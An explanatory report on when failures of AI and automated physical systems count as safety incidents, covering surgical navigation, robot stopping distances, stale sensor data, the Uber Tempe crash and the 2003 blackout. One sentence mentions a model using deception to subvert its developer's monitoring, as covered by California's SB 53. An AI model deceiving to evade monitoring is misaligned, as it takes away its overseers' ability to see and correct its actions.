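A stream of false alarms should count as an incident when someone responds by muting the alarm, raising its threshold without approval, or leaving a real alarm unanswered. It is then one incident with a date, instead of one for each false alarm. Every alarm system produces some false alarms, so if they were enough to count as an incident, every plant would have a permanent one. A fixed limit on their number wouldn't solve this, because a number that a crew of six can tolerate may overwhelm one person on a night shift. An investigator can check whether people's actions changed,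 though this rule will miss crews who have stopped paying attention but have not yet had a real alarm to ignore.

### What the 2025 guidance recommends

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies warn that alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents. These errors also add to operators' mental load, distract them, and may lead to further human error.

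The agencies advise plant owners to learn how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, which is the calculation above. In their generator example, false alarms must be rare and give operators enough context to act on them. They don't say how rare, and based on the calculation, no single figure seems likely to suit every fault.

The guidance also covers drift, the loss of accuracy that can occur when new data differ from a model's training data, for example after a change in the production process. Drift can make a poor alarm much worse. If it raised the detector's false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, only about 3% of alarms would be right. Operators who rely too much on AI can also miss critical information whenever the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to run the equipment without it.

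The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because the models can fabricate plausible but false answers. In a press release, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) recommends including a human in critical decisions.

That recommendation makes sense, but it doesn't address misleading outputs. If a language model invents a pressure reading and an operator acts on it, the plant is no safer for having a human make the decision. The agencies recognize in their guidance that fabricated answers can give operators false information. Operators need both the authority to decide and a source of information that doesn't pass through the model. The guidance is voluntary and includes no data on how often such failures occur.

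### Surgical navigation

A surgical navigation system tracks the tip of an instrument inside a patient and marks its position on a scan. The surgeon may not be able to see the tip directly, so an error on the screen can make the surgeon misplace the instrument.

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, its navigation system for sinus surgery. According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the three years before the change, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since.

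According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the surgeon's instruments were. Two patients had strokes after a major artery was damaged, and both sued. One patient's lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any injury.

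If the display was wrong as alleged, these cases clearly meet the test, since a surgeon who knew the instrument was beside the carotid artery would have acted differently. But an adverse-event report does not establish cause. According to Tuoi Tre News, such reports often lack detail, and several can describe the same event. The rise in reports is also hard to interpret without knowing how many operations used TruDi in each period, since more operations would produce more reports even if the error rate stayed the same.

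A recall gives firmer evidence of a false display. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), one software version showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Possible consequences included a cerebrospinal fluid leak, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull. The FDA recorded the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI. An earlier recall, in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022* (2021), covered 1,543 incorrectly calibrated TruDi suction instruments. It warned of damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve if the surgeon did not notice the error.

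A false position meets the test whether a learned component, a software update or poor calibration caused it. Whether an AI law applies may still depend on the cause, but investigators can establish that later.

Even a working navigation system can appear more precise than it is. A summary of the FDA clearance for TruDi suction instruments, hosted by Innolitics, lists a root mean square location accuracy of 2 millimetres or better. Individual errors can be much larger than this average. Nine errors of 1 millimetre and one of 5.5 millimetres would meet the limit, but a single marker on a scan would not show that spread.

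### Malfunctions that count without an injury

US law requires medical-device manufacturers to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report information that reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned and would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if the malfunction recurred.

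FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include all claims in its labeling, or otherwise to perform as intended. The FDA presumes that a malfunction will recur, so a manufacturer can't dismiss one as an isolated event. A malfunction is reportable if a recurrence would be "likely" to cause death or serious injury, and the FDA counts any chance that is "not remote" as likely.

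The rule avoids much of the guesswork about near misses. The maker of a navigation system that displays a false position has to judge what the same error could do next time, not how close the instrument came to an artery. Even if the surgeon notices the error and stops before the patient is harmed, the maker must still report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. The rule also covers indirect contributions to harm, so it includes diagnostic devices that harm patients only through a doctor's decision.

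Many errors fall outside the rule because a manufacturer need not report a malfunction if a qualified person, such as a physician or biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause death or serious injury. The manufacturer must keep the information behind that decision. Filing a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused anything, so manufacturers have one less reason not to report.

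The malfunction clause can bring in many more reports. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, published the FDA's figures on reports about a Medtronic surgical-navigation tracker from January 2013 to March 2017. Of the 196 reports, 160 concerned malfunctions, so a rule limited to deaths and serious injuries would have covered only 36. Even so, the reports contained too little information for the FDA to determine whether using other companies' instruments had led to the adverse events.

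A manufacturer can also attribute a problem to the user. The FDA guidance does not require a report for an event that results solely from user error, with no other performance issue and no device-related death or serious injury. Tuoi Tre News describes at least 16 reports, none mentioning an injury, that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal event and that some of the others involved problems with data display.

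A confusing display is one way a system misleads its operator. The FDA notes that user errors often reflect problems with labeling, the user interface or other parts of the design. Before a manufacturer classifies an operator's misunderstanding of a display as user error, it should have to establish what the screen showed and what a competent user would have understood from it.

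## Unsafe physical actions, including actions not taken

A confusing display does harm only if someone acts on it. When software controls a machine directly, its commands move the machine without anyone judging them first, so the failure is unsafe actuation.

STPA, the hazard-analysis method explained in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), divides unsafe actuation into four forms. The table lists them as in Thomas (2013), with an example of each.

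| Fault in the control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | A warehouse robot does not brake when a worker steps into its path |
| Given when it is unsafe | A car's computer shifts into Park while the car is moving |
| Given too early or too late | One robot arm lets go of a block before the other arm has gripped it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A robot forklift on a ramp releases its brake before it has come to rest |

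*STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2023), the source of the Park example, describes an unsafe control action in four parts: the controller (the computer), the type of fault (the command is given), the action (shift to Park) and the context (the vehicle is moving). The context is essential because the same command is harmless in a parked car, so a log that lists only commands can't show which were unsafe.

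### When a missing action counts

If the planner never sends a needed brake command, the log has no entry for it, so an engineer who searches the log for bad commands will not find the omission. At any moment there are countless things a machine is not doing, so a definition of a safety incident has to specify which omissions count.

Under a workable test, an action or inaction counts as unsafe actuation if it created a hazard or left one in place, and the machine had a safer option. The first condition excludes a robot that does not brake in an empty aisle. The second excludes events that no machine could have prevented, such as a person falling from a ledge directly in front of the wheels. Investigators should check for safer options throughout the machine's approach to the danger, not just at the last moment. Otherwise a company could argue that by the time its software recognized the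 danger, it was too late to stop.

The test does not require a malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI and stresses that each AI might operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard.

The Learjet's computer, which also operated as designed, increased thrust when the pilots were trying to stop. In an earlier crash, in September 1993, software withheld braking on Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw in a crosswind. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels hydroplaned on the wet runway. Before allowing full braking, the software required signs that the aircraft was on the ground, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. According to Thomas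 (2018), it withheld the wheel brakes for 4 seconds and reverse thrust for 9 seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus responded by lowering the load threshold to 2 tons.

An investigator could describe the braking at Warsaw as missing for the first 4 seconds or as late over the whole landing. This choice doesn't affect whether the event counts as a safety incident.

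### Silent physical-action failure

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) formally defines cases where a machine takes a dangerous action and nothing reports an error. Because Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, he may have a commercial interest in the independent authorization layer that his review finds missing from existing systems.

His definition applies at the moment when a planner's proposal is about to become movement. It uses these symbols:

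- *a* is the proposed action, such as a speed command.
- *s* is the machine's estimate of the state of the world, and *s̄* is the true state, which the machine cannot fully observe.
- *C* is the set of constraints in force. Each constraint is a formula *c*(*a*, *s*) that gives a number, and the action satisfies it when *c*(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0.
- *e* is the evidence available as the machine runs, such as sensor health and measures of uncertainty.
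- *G* is the authorization function. It takes *a*, *s*, *C* and *e* and returns a decision, *ρ*, which is to authorize the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or escalate to a person.

For example, a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second becomes *c* = speed − 1.5. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s scores −0.3 and satisfies the constraint, while one moving at 1.8 m/s scores 0.3 and breaks it.

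Two further values describe whether the decision was sound. *M* is 1 if *G* would also authorize the action given the true state, so that *G*(*a*, *s̄*, *C*, *e*) = authorize, and 0 if it would not. *V* is 1 if the evidence is sufficient to commit to the movement, and 0 if it is not. The failure indicator *F* is then:

*F* = 1 if *ρ* = authorize and (*M* = 0 or *V* = 0); otherwise *F* = 0

When *F* is 1, a silent physical-action failure has occurred. It is silent because the software keeps running normally. The formula does not include the planner's confidence in its own proposal.

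The definition has two gaps. First, *M* is only as good as its list of constraints, just as Obi and colleagues' test is only as good as its list of foreseeable hazardous situations. Second, *F* can be 1 only if the system authorizes something. This covers a moving robot that fails to brake, because the system authorizes its continued motion, but not a check that wrongly blocks an emergency stop or an idle plant controller that never proposes to close a valve. Both of these omitted cases can be unsafe actuation because they leave a hazard in place.

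### A robot that cannot stop in time

Or illustrates the definition with a warehouse robot that receives the instruction "move to the target pallet" and proposes to drive along an aisle. The distance it needs is:

*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*b*) + *m*

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *τ* is the delay between sensing and braking, *b* is the deceleration its brakes can achieve, and *m* is a safety margin. In Or's example, the speed is 1.2 m/s, the delay 0.25 seconds, the deceleration 1.6 m/s² and the margin 0.2 metres:

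- The robot travels 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 metres before it starts to brake.
- It travels another 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.45 metres while braking.
- With the margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres.

An obstruction blocks part of the robot's view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space. The distance needed minus the distance available must not exceed zero, but here it is 0.15 metres, so the system should block the movement, modify it or use a fallback. Slowing to 1.0 m/s would be enough, because the robot would then need only about 0.76 metres.

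The system might still authorize 1.2 m/s if an out-of-date map or a hidden pallet makes the aisle look clear. A filter for harmful instructions would pass the order because fetching a pallet isn't malicious. The motor controller may accept the speed because it treats the map as correct. The system lacks a check on whether the robot's information about the aisle is reliable enough to act on.

The robot can break this constraint without hitting anything. It needs 0.75 metres to stop, excluding the margin, so if the brakes perform as assumed, it stops 5 centimetres before the end of the space known to be clear. The margin allows for a slippery floor or worn brakes.

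### Should a lucky action count?

Suppose the robot drives on at 1.2 m/s and the hidden part of the aisle turns out to be empty. The true state permitted the action, so *M* is 1, but the evidence was insufficient, so *V* is 0. Under Or's definition, this is a failure even though nobody was in danger.

That seems right for this robot. A robot moving too fast to stop within the space it has detected as clear is in a hazardous state, whether or not anyone is behind the pallet. The company controls the robot's speed, and the aisle was empty only by luck.

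The evidence condition is too broad on its own, though. If a robot's rules require every camera to work, losing the rear camera sets *V* to 0 even while the robot is driving forward and could not hit anything behind it. Someone also has to decide how much evidence is enough. A cautious company that demands more evidence will record more failures than a careless competitor with identical robots, and either company could improve its record by demanding less.

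It would be better to count an unsupported action only if the evidence left open a realistic state in which the action would have been dangerous. The drive down the aisle would count, but the missing rear camera would not. People could still argue about what is realistic, but sensor coverage and stopping distance would settle many cases. Under a similar rule that Or describes for authorizing actions, every constraint must hold in the worst state within the range of uncertainty.

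This rule could still produce many entries. If one faulty check lets through a hundred movements in a shift, they should count as one incident, just as a stream of false alarms would.

The evidence condition also has a practical advantage. To find *M*, an investigator has to reconstruct the true state, perhaps after someone has moved the pallet, whereas *V* depends on the evidence the system had at the time. For each decision, Or proposes recording the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the constraints, the evidence and any fallback. With that record, an investigator could judge the evidence without knowing what was behind the pallet.

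### Unsafe runs and failed tasks

A robot can fail at its task without endangering anyone, and it can complete its task dangerously. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAST*, separated these outcomes by deliberately introducing faults into simulated robots. They used six tasks, including opening a microwave and passing a block from one arm to the other, and two learned control policies. Their eight kinds of fault covered the whole path from input to movement:

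- hiding the target object in the camera image;
- removing the target from a written instruction, or swapping the roles of two objects in it;
- moving an object or changing its friction;
- overriding a gripper command, delaying an arm's commands, or changing when one arm releases an object to the other.

The researchers ran 1,600 simulations with a fault, 200 for each kind of fault. They repeated each run exactly and paired it with a control run in which the intervention changed nothing. After confirming that the fault had taken effect in each faulty run, they checked whether the robot met the dangerous condition, whether it broke a safety requirement, and whether it completed the task.

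| Outcome | What happened | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety failure | The robot met the dangerous condition and broke a safety requirement | 699 (43.7%) |
| Successful defence | The robot met the dangerous condition and broke no requirement | 531 (33.2%) |
| Ordinary task failure | The task failed without a safety violation | 370 (23.1%) |

No control run produced a false report of a safety failure. The method also has categories for invalid tests, infrastructure errors and faults that never expose the robot to danger, but none of the 1,600 runs fell into them.

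In the 370 ordinary failures, the robots never reached the condition that the fault was meant to create, so these runs are not evidence that the robots were safe. Of the 1,230 runs that did reach it, about 57% broke a safety requirement. Mistimed release was the worst fault, with a safety failure in all 200 runs. These figures describe robots under sabotage, so they do not measure how often such robots fail in normal use.

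"Successful defence" may also be too generous a label for some runs. Tian and colleagues define it as safely avoiding, refusing, stopping, correcting or recovering, but they describe the 531 runs only as meeting the challenge without a violation, which some robots may have done by luck.

A separate experiment compared ways of choosing faults. The researchers' own method produced 515 valid runs, of which 182 were safety failures. In 82 of those (45%), the robot still completed its task, so a company that investigated only failed tasks would have missed them.

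In one such run, the researchers changed the instruction "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot released an object in the wrong position, then carried on and met the test for task completion. It broke a requirement that the container be no more than 5 centimetres horizontally or 3 centimetres vertically from the plate's centre. In a real kitchen, that error might cause a mess but no injury or damage. In the study, a "safety failure" is a breach of a requirement set in advance, and not every breach would be a hazard outside the simulation. The researchers did not test physical robots, whose contact forces, sensing and timing can differ from those in the simulation.

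### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events from the vehicle's data.

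| Time before impact | Speed | Classification and predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | Unknown object, vehicle or bicycle, either static or travelling in the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | No emergency braking for one second |
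| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert and gradual slowdown |

The car lost a little speed before the slowdown began, but only because it was preparing for a planned right turn.

The software detected the pedestrian early enough but never classified her correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

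By then, braking within the software's limits could not have prevented the collision. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching that limit took 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The design also ruled out maximum braking just to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, however, the car was still about 74 metres away. It could have stopped in roughly 42 metres within the same limits, not counting any delay before the brakes responded. A safer action was available, so the crash meets the test for unsafe actuation. The car did not brake as needed for several seconds, then slowed too late. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

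The operator also contributed to the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, and braked after the impact. NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause.

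The investigators also found that Uber had contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and its self-driving unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

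An incident record that listed only the probable cause would include the operator's distraction but omit the car's failure to brake. If the operator had been watching and had braked in time, the software would have made the same error, but the event would have been a near miss. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. The company told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

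## Out-of-date information and lost monitoring

In stale-state operation, a machine acts on measurements that are out of date. Even if it interprets them correctly, it can act dangerously because the scene has changed since it took them. Uber's test car, by contrast, had current measurements of the pedestrian but misinterpreted them. Loss of observability means that people can no longer track what the machine is doing. A single broken radio link can cause both problems if a robot keeps driving based on its last image of the street while its remote operator looks at a black screen.

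### How a machine's picture gets old

Data age is the time between a sensor's measurement and the action that relies on it. Some delay is unavoidable even when every part works. If a robot needs 0.05 seconds to capture an image, 0.15 to recognize what is in it, 0.1 to plan and 0.1 to apply the brakes, it always acts on an image 0.4 seconds old. Faults add to this delay or hide it.

| Cause | What happens | A check that misses it |
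|---|---|---|
| Slow processing | Every image arrives on schedule, but late | Are new images arriving? |
| Dropped frames | The planner reuses the last image it received | Is the planner still sending commands? |
| Timestamp error | An image carries the wrong capture time | Is the calculated age within the limit? |
| Delayed command | The picture was current at the decision, but the command then waited in a queue | Was the picture fresh when the planner decided? |
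| Old map | The robot loaded the map today, but a surveyor made it last spring | When did the robot load the map? |
| Lagging digital twin | The twin refreshes every second from readings ten minutes old | When did the twin last refresh? |

Most of these checks fail because they measure whether the software is active, not when a sensor last took a reading. The timestamp error is worse because it causes even checks that measure the time of the last reading to fail.

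A digital twin is a running software model of a plant or machine. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (Amiri, 2026) distinguishes it from a digital shadow, which receives data automatically but has no automatic effect on the equipment. A twin can also send corrections or commands back. This affects how to classify a lag, because a twin that falls behind can move the machine using out-of-date data, whereas a delayed shadow can at worst give an operator misleading output.

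Engineers also use digital twins to test changes before making them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes twins that simulate and validate changes to data centres, networks and energy systems. If the twin is ten minutes out of date, a successful test shows only that the change would have been safe ten minutes ago.

### The position-error bound

For moving objects, a short calculation gives the largest error that old data can cause. Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight toward each other. The sensor measured a distance *D* between them, and the measurement is now *A* seconds old. Since then the robot has covered at most *v*ᵣ*A* and the person at most *v*ₚ*A*, where *v*ᵣ and *v*ₚ are their top speeds over that time. The true distance is therefore at least *D* − (*v*ᵣ + *v*ₚ)*A*, which gives:

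possible position error ≤ closing speed × data age = (*v*ᵣ + *v*ₚ) × *A*

A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s approach each other at 3.1 m/s. If the robot's image is 0.4 seconds old, the person may be 1.24 metres closer than it shows, with 0.60 metres due to the robot's movement and 0.64 metres due to the person's. The robot can correct for most of its own movement by measuring how far its wheels have turned since the image was taken, but wheel sensors can't measure the person's movement.

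The bound is only as accurate as the speeds used to calculate it. If the person is a child running at 3 m/s, the possible error rises to 1.8 metres. The bound also covers only the time before the robot starts to brake. Or's example of stopping distance involved a warehouse robot and a stationary obstruction, but a robot that meets a walking person also has to allow for how far the person walks while it slows down.

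### Why a fixed timeout is not enough

The simplest safeguard is a timeout, which stops the machine when its data are older than a set limit. To calculate that limit, take the gap between the robot and the person in the robot's latest data and subtract the distance needed for braking, including how far the person walks in that time. Dividing the remaining distance by the closing speed gives the maximum age of data on which the robot can safely act.

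| Planned action | Closing speed | Spare distance | Oldest acceptable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive toward a person who is close | 3.1 m/s | 0.62 m | 0.2 s |
| Drive toward a person farther away | 3.1 m/s | 3.1 m | 1 s |
| Creep toward a fixed rack | 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m | 2 s |
| Stay parked | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | No limit |

A timeout of 0.5 seconds would allow a collision with the nearby person and would also stop the robot needlessly on its way to the rack. No single timeout works in both situations, because the right limit depends on how fast the surroundings change and what the robot is about to do.

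Not everything has a top speed. The temperature in a chemical reactor may drift up and down at random, so a worst-case bound is hard to set and a probability is more useful. *TRW* (2026) models a quantity that wanders in this way and an action that is safe only on one side of a boundary. Let *d* be the distance from the last reading to the boundary, *δ* the age of that reading, and *σ* the rate of wandering. The chance that the quantity is past the boundary when the machine acts is then:

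P = Φ(−*d* / (*σ*√*δ*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a temperature typically wanders by 0.5 °C in one minute, and adding an ingredient is unsafe above 80 °C. After four minutes the typical drift is 1 °C, because it grows with the square root of time. If the last reading was 79 °C, the chance that the reactor is now too hot is about 16%. If it was 77 °C, the chance is about 0.1%. The data are equally old in both cases, but only the 77 °C reading could reasonably support the action. After 16 minutes even that reading leaves a chance of nearly 7%.

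*TRW* also finds that some of this risk cannot be removed by additional observation. If a delay of *δ* always separates the newest possible reading from the action, additional observation may change the distance to the boundary, but it cannot shorten the delay.

A slow safety check can itself add a long delay. In *Approved Too Late* (2026), a language model judges whether a proposed action is acceptable, and the plant keeps changing between the approval and the action. If a model takes two seconds to approve a movement, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels three metres in that time. An approval that was right when the check began may be wrong by the time it ends. Obi and colleagues' gate partly avoids this problem because its contract sets conditions that must hold throughout the movement as well as at the start.

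### Age limits and divergence limits

An engineer can limit how far a model differs from reality instead of limiting the age of its data. If *x* is the true value and *x̂* is the value in the model, a divergence limit requires |*x* − *x̂*| ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is the largest error the planned action can tolerate. If *x* changes no faster than a rate *L* and the model keeps its last correct reading, the divergence is at most *L* × *A* when the data has age *A*, so limiting age also limits divergence. The position-error bound is the same rule with the closing speed as *L*.

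Suppose a gauge showed a tank at 70% one minute ago, and the level can change by at most 0.1 points per second. The level is now between 64% and 76%. If the limit is 90%, adding another 10 points is safe, but adding 20 could exceed it.

A divergence limit is closer to what matters for safety than an age limit. A twin with good physics can predict the level well for several minutes without a new reading, and an age limit would stop it unnecessarily. A divergence limit can also catch a twin whose data are fresh but whose pump model is wrong. But nobody can calculate the divergence without a current measurement of the real plant. If the link fails, the last known divergence may look small for hours. A clock still works during the outage, so a plant needs both a comparison whenever a measurement arrives and an allowance for error that grows until the next one.

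In *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State*, Cosandal and Ulukus (2026) measure staleness as the time since the twin's current estimate was last correct. Ordinary data age ignores how the source changes. If a valve has stayed closed for an hour, a reading from an hour ago has a staleness of zero. If the valve opened ten minutes ago and the twin still shows it closed, the staleness is ten minutes. For a simplified source that switches among a fixed set of states, they prove that more frequent sampling lowers staleness. The measure would suit an investigator who can later recover the valve's true history. A controller cannot calculate it directly during operation because that requires the valve's true position, which the twin is there to estimate.

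### Freshness rules from 2026

Several recent papers replace the single timeout with separate limits for different data. *Distributed Linear Bandits for Freshness-Aware Preprocessing in MEC-Enabled Digital Twin Networks* (2026) gives each class of update its own freshness requirement. Under its rules, a late result reduces the recorded age only if it is newer than the twin's current data, so a delayed duplicate can't make old data look fresh. The paper assumes that every change of configuration begins with new measurements, which resets all ages to zero. A plant that restarts its twin from a saved file would violate that assumption.

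*ChurnBench* (2026) reports tests of stale data in AI agents that look up stored records, not in physical machines. Of the 15 errors from stale data, 14 involved prices, which the system refreshed every seven days. The other involved contract terms, which it refreshed every thirty days but which seldom changed. User status and assignments, which it refreshed daily, produced no errors. Without scheduled refreshes, user status and assignments accounted for 25 of 45 errors. *ChurnBench* concludes that exposure to stale data depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, the same product as in the position-error bound.

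A warehouse could limit the age of position data to a tenth of a second for people, minutes for pallets and months for walls. It would need tighter limits for riskier actions, because a pallet position that is recent enough for planning a route may be too old for sliding forks under the pallet.

*Darpan* (2026), a framework for digital twins of computing systems, lets a controller choose an action based on a saved snapshot. Just before execution, the framework tests the action against the current physical state and accepts or rejects it. The checks include whether resources are available and whether a computer is reachable. A robot would need equivalent checks for clear space and stopping distance.

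Some of the proposals are untested as complete systems. Amiri requires connected twins to have a policy for synchronizing time, but presents the architecture as a concept that still needs field validation. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, include risk-tiered validation in their design for telecom networks but leave evaluation of the whole platform to future work. *Approved Too Late* likewise defers a comparison with older methods that switch to a backup controller. The case for tiered limits on moving machines therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic.

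### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Every rule based on the age of data assumes that the timestamps are right. On May 22, 2021, that assumption failed while NASA's Ingenuity helicopter was flying on Mars. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains what happened.

Ingenuity estimated its motion from an inertial unit, which measured acceleration and rotation. Small errors in those measurements build up quickly, so the software corrected the estimate using a downward-facing camera that took 30 images a second. It used each image's timestamp to predict where rocks and ripples should appear at that moment. It treated any difference between the prediction and the image as an error in its estimate of position, speed or tilt, and adjusted the estimate.

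About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch caused Ingenuity to lose one image. The loss was minor, but every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software therefore compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to swing back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked. The software did not detect that the timestamps were wrong, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*.

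Even a small timing error matters at speed. If the timestamps were off by one image interval, a thirtieth of a second, a helicopter flying at its planned 4 m/s would have moved about 13 centimetres. The error would have recurred with every image, leaving the software no time to settle.

An age limit might not have helped, because the software would have calculated each image's age from the faulty timestamps. The software did measure divergence, as the gap between predicted and observed features, but it always attributed that gap to the helicopter's motion rather than to the timestamps. Numbering the images in sequence might have revealed that one was missing.

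Ingenuity landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. NASA credits a control system designed to tolerate large errors, including timing errors, and an earlier decision to ignore the camera in the final phase of descent. The helicopter stopped swinging once the software no longer used the images.

### When old data becomes an incident

Missing or out-of-date sensor data is a safety incident if the machine kept acting when its surroundings could realistically have changed enough since the last good measurement to make the action hazardous. Otherwise, it is a maintenance fault. Cameras drop frames all the time, so a definition that counted every dropped frame would be useless. The same standard applies to the robot that drove too fast down a half-hidden aisle, except that its information was limited by an obstruction rather than by elapsed time.

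Suppose a robot and a walking person are closing at 3.1 m/s, with 2 metres to spare, when the robot's camera freezes. After 0.3 seconds, the person could be 0.93 metres closer than the picture shows, which still leaves room to stop. If the robot brakes then, an engineer should log a camera fault. If it drives on for a second, the possible error grows to 3.1 metres, which exceeds the 2-metre margin. That counts as an incident even if the person had actually stopped walking.

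A company can choose the speed and spacing of its robots, and a robot that slows down as its data age will rarely use up its margin. This weakens the objection that the test relies on worst cases that hardly ever happen. The word "realistically" also limits the test, so inside a locked cell with no people, the closing speed is only the robot's own speed.

By itself, Ingenuity's single lost image would have been a maintenance fault. The rest of the flight was a near miss because the helicopter kept flying on wrongly timed images, which could have led to its loss. Harm includes damage to property, so this counts as a near miss even though there are no people on Mars.

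### Ways to lose sight of a machine

The people responsible for a machine may be unable to monitor it even when the machine's own data is current. The most obvious cause is a loss of telemetry, the measurements and status messages that the machine sends to its supervisors. If the screen goes black, the operator at least knows that something is wrong.

Silent alarm failure is especially dangerous because operators hear nothing, just as they would if the plant were healthy. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a message that the alarm system sends at fixed intervals. If it sends one every minute, a missing message reveals the failure within about a minute. The heartbeat has to pass through the same software as real alarms, because one sent by a separate program may continue long after the alarms have stopped working.

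Missing logs matter mostly when someone later investigates what happened. An operator may watch a robot throughout its shift and still be unable to establish, a day later, what data its planner was using when it turned. If the log does not record when that data was captured, an investigator cannot calculate its age and therefore cannot apply the test for stale-state operation.

Monitoring can also depend on the judgement of the system being monitored. A fleet of delivery robots, for example, might upload video only when the planner detects a person at close range. If the planner fails to recognize a child and the robot passes within a few centimetres, the company receives no video. Thousands of uneventful clips keep arriving, but the filter removes the events that supervisors most need to see. This is a loss of observability because the filter hides a whole class of errors from everyone,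 whereas an incomplete summary that leads to one bad decision is a misleading output. California's SB 53 covers an extreme version of the problem, in which a model uses deception to subvert its developer's monitoring, but a filter like this one can hide errors without any deception.

Reviewing a random sample of unfiltered video would reveal misses, but slowly. If the planner misses 20 people a month and the company reviews a random 1% of all footage, the chance of catching at least one miss is about 18% in a month and 91% in a year. A trigger that does not depend on the planner, such as a separate proximity sensor, would work faster.

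### The alarms that stopped on August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Much of the joint US–Canadian task force's final report, published in 2004, concerns people who did not know that their tools had failed.

FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost the alarms in its control room at about 14:14. The operators relied on these alarms to learn of changes on the grid, but received no notice that they had stopped. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, for which the operators had received no alarm. The main computer that ran the alarms failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the machines but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked again.

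Three high-voltage lines then sagged into trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. The operators did not realize that their alarms had failed until about 15:42, almost an hour and a half later. At 16:06 another major line disconnected and an uncontrollable cascade began, which was largely over within about seven minutes.

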